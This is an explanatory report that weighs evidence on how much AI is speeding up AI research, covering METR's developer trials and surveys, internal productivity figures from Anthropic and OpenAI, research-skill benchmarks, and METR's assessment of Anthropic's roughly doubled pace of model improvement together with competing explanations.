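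Delays between model releases make growing help from AI look like fixed help in trend data. Suppose a laboratory gets a much better research model every six months. Its researchers use the same model between releases, so progress may jump and then start to fade, as it does when help never grows. An observer has to compare several generations to see whether each model speeds up research by more than the last. Three generations take a year and a half, and the laboratory's outside inputs will have grown a great deal in that time.

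A long delay also limits how quickly the strongest feedback can become visible. Burtsev finds that in this situation the growth rate of a small extra improvement is at most the natural logarithm of the loop gain, divided by the delay. With a loop gain of 1.1 and a delay of half a year, an extra improvement takes at least 3.6 years to double, no matter how much research the laboratory does.

According to Ord, a fixed delay also rules out infinite capability in finite time, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Growth could still be extremely fast. The infinite value in the earlier table depends on the assumption that better AI helps research immediately, so it should not be taken as a forecast for year five.

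Delays affect outside inputs as well. A laboratory may order chips long before it uses them, and a model may reach the public months after the laboratory starts using it for research. If progress accelerates in the month a new AI tool appears, the cause could be the tool, a newly opened data center, or a method discovered the year before.

### Measurements that could separate the causes

The most direct remedy is to measure inputs as well as results. For models released since 2024, outsiders have only uncertain estimates of training compute. If laboratories published the figures, researchers could subtract compute's contribution and see how much faster efficiency was growing. In the worked example, this would distinguish the laboratory that bought more chips from the one whose research sped up. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for estimates of efficiency at several sizes of training run,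 because an old method that works better at larger scales can look like new research.

Explaining faster growth in efficiency also requires data on the people, AI and compute used in the research. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to report how many researchers and engineers they have, counted separately, and how much compute they use for experiments and for running AI researchers. Almost no data exist on how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows very rapid adoption, but we can't tell how important this input has become without knowing the starting share.

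Experiments could show how much each input contributes. A laboratory could randomly assign different amounts of staff and experimental compute to research teams, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either alone, a shortage of chips could keep extra AI researchers from speeding up progress. Managers' estimates would be weaker evidence than a trial, but they would still bear directly on how much each input contributes.

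To tell whether feedback is above the threshold, researchers need to know how its strength changes between model generations. Burtsev proposes measuring how much a better model raises research productivity, how much of that gain survives testing and reaches the next model, and how quickly further progress gets harder. If an AI system proposes a thousand improvements but people have time to test only ten, most of its potential contribution is lost. Ord suggests that laboratories might have to report how long each round of development takes, especially for pretraining and for training on tasks with checkable answers.

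The price of computing power is a signal from outside the laboratories. Todd reasons that if algorithms improved much faster than the supply of chips grew, each chip could do more valuable work and its price should rise. But more customers or construction delays could also raise the price, so this signal is useful mainly in combination with others.

Access to a laboratory's internal records still leaves some ambiguity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations. Comparing laboratories whose staff and chips grow at different rates could help, as comparing separated regions helped Kremer. If one laboratory's chip supply stalled while its efficiency kept accelerating, feedback from AI would become a more likely explanation. The comparison would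 be less clean than Kremer's, because laboratories read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, while the people of Tasmania had no contact with the mainland.

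## How much AI now speeds up the work of AI researchers

A chart cannot show how much of a rise in AI capability AI itself caused. Another approach is to study researchers and engineers at work and estimate how much more they get done with AI than they would without it. This factor is called uplift, and it depends heavily on the kind of work.

Suppose an engineer spends half of each week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. AI makes the coding ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The same work now takes 55 percent of a week, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast overall. The laboratory's research speeds up by less if its experiments still wait for chips. Growth in AI capability speeds up even less, because part of it comes from larger training runs. A tenfold speedup in coding could therefore produce only a modest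 speedup in AI progress.

### Trials and surveys of software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

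The slowdown result is out of date, because it was measured with tools from a time when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

The follow-up trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to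 risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part.

When developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial understates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5 percent of the time on nine of them and 90 percent on the tenth. The true saving is 13.5 percent, but if the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is 5 percent. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. Both problems grow as the tools improve.

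METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work, which can differ. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the week is unchanged, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI, but the website may add little to the academic's research. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on how METR worded the question about value.

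The median respondent to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

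### Records from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither the trials nor the survey focused on the leading laboratories, where staff use stronger models and use them more. The most detailed figures from a laboratory appear in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay by Favaro and Clark:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80 percent in May 2026 |
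| Code merged per engineer per day | Level of 2024 | 8 times that level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Speedup that Claude achieved on code for training a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025 | About 52-fold in April 2026 |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher who had taken a wrong turn | 51 percent in November 2025 | 64 percent in April 2026 |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by Claude | 26 percent in late 2025 | 76 percent in May 2026 |

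The first two rows describe the amount of code, which is a poor measure of its value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI also lets people produce a lot of low-value code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but no manager would have assigned someone to them for four years, so counting them as four years of saved labor would exaggerate AI's contribution.

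In the training-speed test, Claude gets working code and tries to make it run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude has reached a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold one, so Claude is far better than people at this narrow task. This does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and laboratories have already removed much of it from the code they use for large training runs.

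To compare Claude's research decisions with people's, Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. The researcher had gone wrong in all of these cases, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude makes better decisions than people in general. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 percent with an earlier model to 64 percent is better evidence of progress, since Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

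OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

These figures measure how much AI is used, not how much it accomplishes, and an agent can run all day without finding anything useful. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI has the same limitation.

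Some of OpenAI's data measure research more directly. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew, so AI may account for only part of the increase. People still steer the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures.

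### What eight times the code implies for research

Thomas Kwa of METR tried in July 2026 to turn Anthropic's eightfold increase in code into an estimate of research output. The simplest version of the calculation treats research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents reflect Kwa's assumption that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If they now produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. That factor depends heavily on the assumed share of time, and would be 1.9 if coding had taken 30 percent and 4.3 if it had taken 70 percent.

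The equation also assumes that code can partly substitute for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and extra code is of little use alone. When σ is high, they are more like butter and margarine, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. For any σ other than 1, the general formula is:

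uplift = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the simple version. The next table uses this formula. Its middle columns start from the eightfold rise in the amount of code, as Kwa does, while its last column assumes that AI makes coding eight times as fast.

| σ | Coding speedup needed to produce 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding afterward | Uplift if the amount of code rises 8-fold | Uplift if coding speed rises 8-fold |
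|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 percent | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50 percent | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 percent | 2.91 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 percent | 3.07 | 5.7 |

The estimated research speedup depends heavily on how well code substitutes for other work (σ) when it is calculated from coding speed, but hardly at all when it is calculated from the amount of code, because that amount also reflects how researchers rearrange their time. When σ is 0.5, researchers with faster tools move most of their time to other work, so they could produce eight times the code only if coding had become 23 times as fast, which would leave them much more time for everything else. When σ is 2, they spend most of their time coding, so a coding speedup of less than fivefold is enough. The two effects almost cancel when the amount of code rises about 7.4-fold, so the stability of the estimate from Anthropic's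 figure is partly luck.

The figure also places a limit on σ. If σ were zero, extra code would be useless without a proportional increase in other work. Even instant coding would free only the half of the week that researchers used to spend on it, so they could at most double their other work and their useful code. An eightfold rise would then be possible only if much of the code were useless.

They may be doing that to some extent. Kwa discusses three ways in which the new code could be worth less than the old:

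- *Longer code.* In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, an eightfold rise is really a 4.4-fold one.
- *Barely useful code.* People build dashboards and extra checks that they would never have written by hand.
- *Enjoyment.* Researchers may spend more time coding than is good for their research because AI has made it more fun.

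In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. Correcting that version for longer code lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. That estimate covers only coding agents, so AI help with other work would raise it.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush suggests that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value. The simple equation would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by asking people to rate samples of old and new code without knowing which is which.

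### The fourfold claim

Anthropic's staff have reported a larger gain than Kwa's. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many employees do their core work several times faster. Such polls have influenced safety decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based its judgment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

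Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "four times" meant. It might mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, including tasks that people took on only because AI made them easy. It might also mean that AI is as useful as quadrupling the workforce. The strongest meaning is that AI is as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. That would be worth more than quadrupling the workforce, because the extra staff would often duplicate each other's work.

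Redwood's best guess for the strongest sense of uplift is about 1.55, although it describes its confidence as low. It then converts uplift into the pace of AI progress in two steps:

research speed = labor speed^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

The second equation assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress and growth in training compute the rest. With experimental compute held at its current level, the equations give these results:

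| Estimate of labor speed | Research speed | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers any labor exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold speedup of labor would make AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. The calculation also gives only the immediate effect, before faster research uses up the easier ideas.

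According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report it published with the model, estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would require about ten times the observed uplift, or roughly 40-fold. A 5.3-fold speedup of labor would be enough under Redwood's equations. Either Anthropic has an unpublished model in which labor matters far less than in Redwood's, or it doesn't take its employees' answer of "four times" literally.

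The table also helps to reconcile Kwa's result with another statement in the system card, that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that researchers can become more than twice as productive while the company's progress speeds up by much less than a factor of two, because progress also depends on chips. The system card's statement is from April 2026. By October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before late 2025, according to a summary by Globaia.

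### Tests of research skill

If AI helped only with coding, the rest of the work would limit how much it could speed up research. Tests of whether AI can design experiments and answer research questions indicate how far beyond coding its help could extend. The results depend a great deal on whether the task has a clear score.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and learn from them. It used eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same rules, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each task.

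The main measure is how efficiently a researcher uses experimental compute. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chips, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

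The quality of the final results grew far more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023. The two trends are compatible because improvements usually get harder to find during a run. If an expert's last 20 hours raise the score only slightly, a model that is slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score in half the time. A small advantage in quality can therefore save a lot of compute. The three-month doubling time matters to a laboratory that is short of chips, but it does not mean that AI's discoveries became twice as good every three months.

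Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most followed known recipes or combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the research literature. The human submissions didn't contain one either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention, so the test can't show whether people are better than models at inventing.

Two other results point to weaknesses in the models. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure this variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which many researchers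 consider the most important part of taste. Even people find this choice hard to grade. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers about which proposal is better only 77 percent of the time.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents less guidance. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking and writing, and additional chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call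 this method a shadow evaluation.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had not expected it. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken systems and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, then dropped them after small tests that could not show whether they worked. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few methods, which failed, and argued that no such method could work.

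The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent all its money in about two days and then failed in similar ways.

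Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's organizers were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The low grades are still hard to dismiss as bias, because the AI reviewers and the agents' own final assessments were negative too. A bigger reason for caution is that the study used an older model, Opus 4.8. Its multiplier on TasteVal was only 0.84, a little over a third of Opus 5.5's, so a newer model might do better on open-ended questions too.

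In an experiment described by Anthropic, AI agents did much better than two human researchers on a research problem with a clear score. The task was to find ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

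In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents also chose the questions. Two AI reviewers rated the agents' five papers high on correctness and lower on novelty, and judged them to be at or near workshop level, which is a lower standard than a main conference's. AI reviews are weaker evidence than the authors' reviews, but they fit the same pattern of sound execution and weaker ideas.

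### How to measure the effect on research

None of these studies measures how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory's research. A laboratory could measure this with the kind of randomized trial that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, in which research teams get different amounts of AI labor. For several months, some teams would work with AI agents and others without them, all with the same number of people and the same experimental compute. The trial would measure how much each team improved a standard model, for example by reducing the compute needed to train it to a given score, rather than counting lines of code or completed tasks. Judges who did not know which teams had used AI would check the results.

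Randomly assigning teams to work with or without AI would prevent people from holding back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, which undermined METR's second trial. But people who rely on AI would be even less willing to take part if they might have to give it up entirely, as METR warns about similar designs. The company would also lose months of work from the teams without AI. METR proposes a smaller step for future surveys, which is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month and then actually take it away from some of them.

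A laboratory could avoid most of these drawbacks by giving a new model to half of its teams a few months before the others. The comparison would measure only the new model's advantage over the previous one, but nobody would have to work without AI. The laboratory would need many teams, because research results depend a lot on luck. If it repeated the experiment with each release, it could also compare several generations of models.

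## Whether AI caused the acceleration measured at Anthropic since October 2025

METR has made the most thorough attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory. From August to October 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration AI had caused. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the published assessment, and some outsiders think a human-made training method or a single larger model could explain the evidence that was published.

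### What METR could see

METR's study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, including data on models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR did not try these models itself but knew when each had become available to most employees. That date is more useful than a public release date for studying feedback, because a model can help with research long before customers see it.

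Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

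Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for some of the most important points. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models. Its staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, METR notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

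### How much progress sped up

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, METR's trend line has risen by about 29 points a year, according to the forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would have been about 15 points a year. Other ways of analyzing the scores give different answers:

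| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test questions. The larger the gap in difficulty between the hardest questions and the rest, the more a model has improved when it begins to answer the hardest ones. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't show which is right.

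METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor way to estimate Anthropic's progress. Which reason is correct matters because a factor of 1.9 means progress sped up by 90%, compared with 40% for a factor of 1.4.

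METR also drew on the evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade.

### What METR credits to AI

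METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's compute figures for each stage of training, and a change large enough to explain the trend would have been hard to miss. If AECI rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, as the ECI does, a laboratory that had been quadrupling its compute every year would have had to increase it more than 30-fold a year to raise the slope from 15 points a year to 29.

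Anthropic could still have sped up because of other outside inputs, such as more researchers or more chips for experiments. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, according to dprkay, and one called it the biggest factor. Another favored a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. Other interviews support a large role for AI. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more ideas. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

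METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, which is different from 80 percent of Anthropic's total progress. With the slopes above, the acceleration is 14 points a year, so AI would account for about 11 points. Without that help, the index would rise by about 18 points a year instead of 29. AI's contribution would therefore be a little under 40 percent of the current pace, plus whatever it already contributed before October 2025.

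METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The timing makes this plausible, because models released then were the product of research from the preceding months, when AI tools were much weaker. AI could have become the main cause later, as better models took on more of the work and the effect of the original causes faded. But METR's reasons for believing that this happened are redacted, as Cotra points out. The published evidence is therefore much stronger for the acceleration than for its cause.

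### Whether AI's help was large enough

If AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, estimates that algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experimental compute matter equally to research, labor would then have to become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the necessary gain might be about tenfold after several months.

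Anthropic's employees reported a gain of about this size. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

More careful estimates from earlier in 2026 were much lower. Kwa's central estimate, from July, was a 2.5-fold gain, which would speed up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.4 under Redwood Research's equations. Supplying 80 percent of a doubling would take roughly a fourfold gain. If METR's judgment is right, either AI's help grew a great deal between the spring and October, or the earlier estimates were too low. Rapid growth is possible, since Anthropic's staff were using stronger models by October.

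### A training method that arrived late

After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The ECI scores of the best available models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The change came mostly from OpenAI, which had just introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, but their trend also steepened by a factor of about two in late 2025, on both the ordinary ECI and AECI.

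Nobody credited AI with OpenAI's acceleration, because AI agents in 2024 were too weak to help much with research. So Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause. Both companies may have sped up when they began using large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to teach their models to reason. If so, Anthropic's acceleration came from a method that humans developed and that Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI did.

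This explanation also accounts for Nostalgebraist's finding that the pace doubled only once at each company. OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI agents too, so if agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's trend should eventually steepen a second time. The lack of a second doubling at OpenAI isn't decisive, because its agents worked fewer total hours than its people until June 2026, and models developed after that may not have reached the public index yet.

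The type of progress also fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, as it can in much of coding and mathematics, and METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks. In METR's November tests, models did much worse when the work required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. If AI assistance had improved every part of model development, one might expect more even gains.

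The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, however, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend steepened. Nostalgebraist's argument concerns large-scale reinforcement learning, so it could still be right if Anthropic began with a small amount of this training and expanded it later in the year.

The method should also contribute less over time. A laboratory that raises the share of its training compute used for reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent gets a fiftyfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, in addition to any growth in its total compute. After that, the share can at most double. In dprkay's view, it already appeared to be very high by late 2026. If Anthropic's progress stays just as fast after the share stops rising, something else must be sustaining it, and AI assistance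 would be a strong candidate. OpenAI's trend is a reason for caution about this inference, since it has stayed roughly straight since 2024. Either the method can support faster progress for two years, or AI began to help before the gains from the method ended.

AI could have caused the acceleration even if the trend after the break is a straight line, because feedback too weak to sustain itself also produces a straight line while outside inputs keep growing.

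### One larger model

The acceleration could also come partly from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, Anthropic's earlier flagship, and it scored far above the Opus models of its time. Mowshowitz notes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. Such a jump would be weak evidence that AI helped with research, because a laboratory can get one by using more compute on a bigger model.

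METR's main evidence against a one-time jump comes from the unreleased models. After such a jump, progress should have returned to its old rate, but the newer internal models kept improving at the faster rate. According to Mowshowitz, adding the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A jump and a lasting change in pace could both have happened. Dprkay fitted new lines to METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos matched the data quite well if the slope afterward was also 1.63 times as steep as before. The ratio rose to 1.69 when Dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos. Dprkay's baseline differs from METR's because it includes models from between October 2025 and Mythos. Dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

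The smaller models' progress is harder to interpret. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the smaller models improved by almost 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. If both rates continued, the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may have trained them to imitate Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly and then slow down. In that case, some of the recent progress came from passing the gains of one large training run on to cheaper models.

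METR's finding about training compute limits how much of the acceleration a jump in compute can explain, but it does not rule out a jump. A company's training compute can follow a steady trend over several years even if one model uses much more than the models just before it. Dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on trend, while Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were substantially below it. Compute figures for individual models would show whether this is right.

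The simplest alternative explanation is that the acceleration looks larger partly because it followed a slow period. Brinsa reports that Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a time before late 2025. Chance could also have contributed, because each slope is based on only a few models.

### Evidence from other laboratories

Time horizons provide a check independent of Anthropic's index. At the start of 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the time horizon of the best models was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the pace roughly doubled, the same change that nostalgebraist found in the ECI. The article forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

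In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or again about tenfold a year. METR had changed its tasks since the earlier estimate, so the comparison is rough, but growth appears to have neither slowed nor sped up again. The lack of a slowdown fits METR's view that AI has started to replace an earlier cause of fast progress, though nostalgebraist's argument better fits the lack of a second acceleration. Neither is strong evidence about Anthropic, because the trend follows the best models from any company.

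METR's November 24 analysis of OpenAI's pretraining found that the models' ability to predict text suddenly began improving faster around March 2026. Reasoning methods are less likely to explain this speedup, because they mostly affect a later phase of training. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that ordinary human research could explain most of it. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model that appeared around that time, as the result of two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all the accumulated ideas at once and use compute that it previously couldn't.

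Gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out, but does not claim to be certain that it happened. The example shows how a backlog of human work can look like a sudden acceleration in research. Something similar could have happened at Anthropic without outsiders knowing.

### Why the cause matters for Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes an early-warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when actual or expected progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and AI automating research is a plausible cause.

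Anthropic's position has moved closer to the threshold during 2026. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes the company as noticeably less confident than before, because models had begun to reach the top scores on its best tests.

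According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

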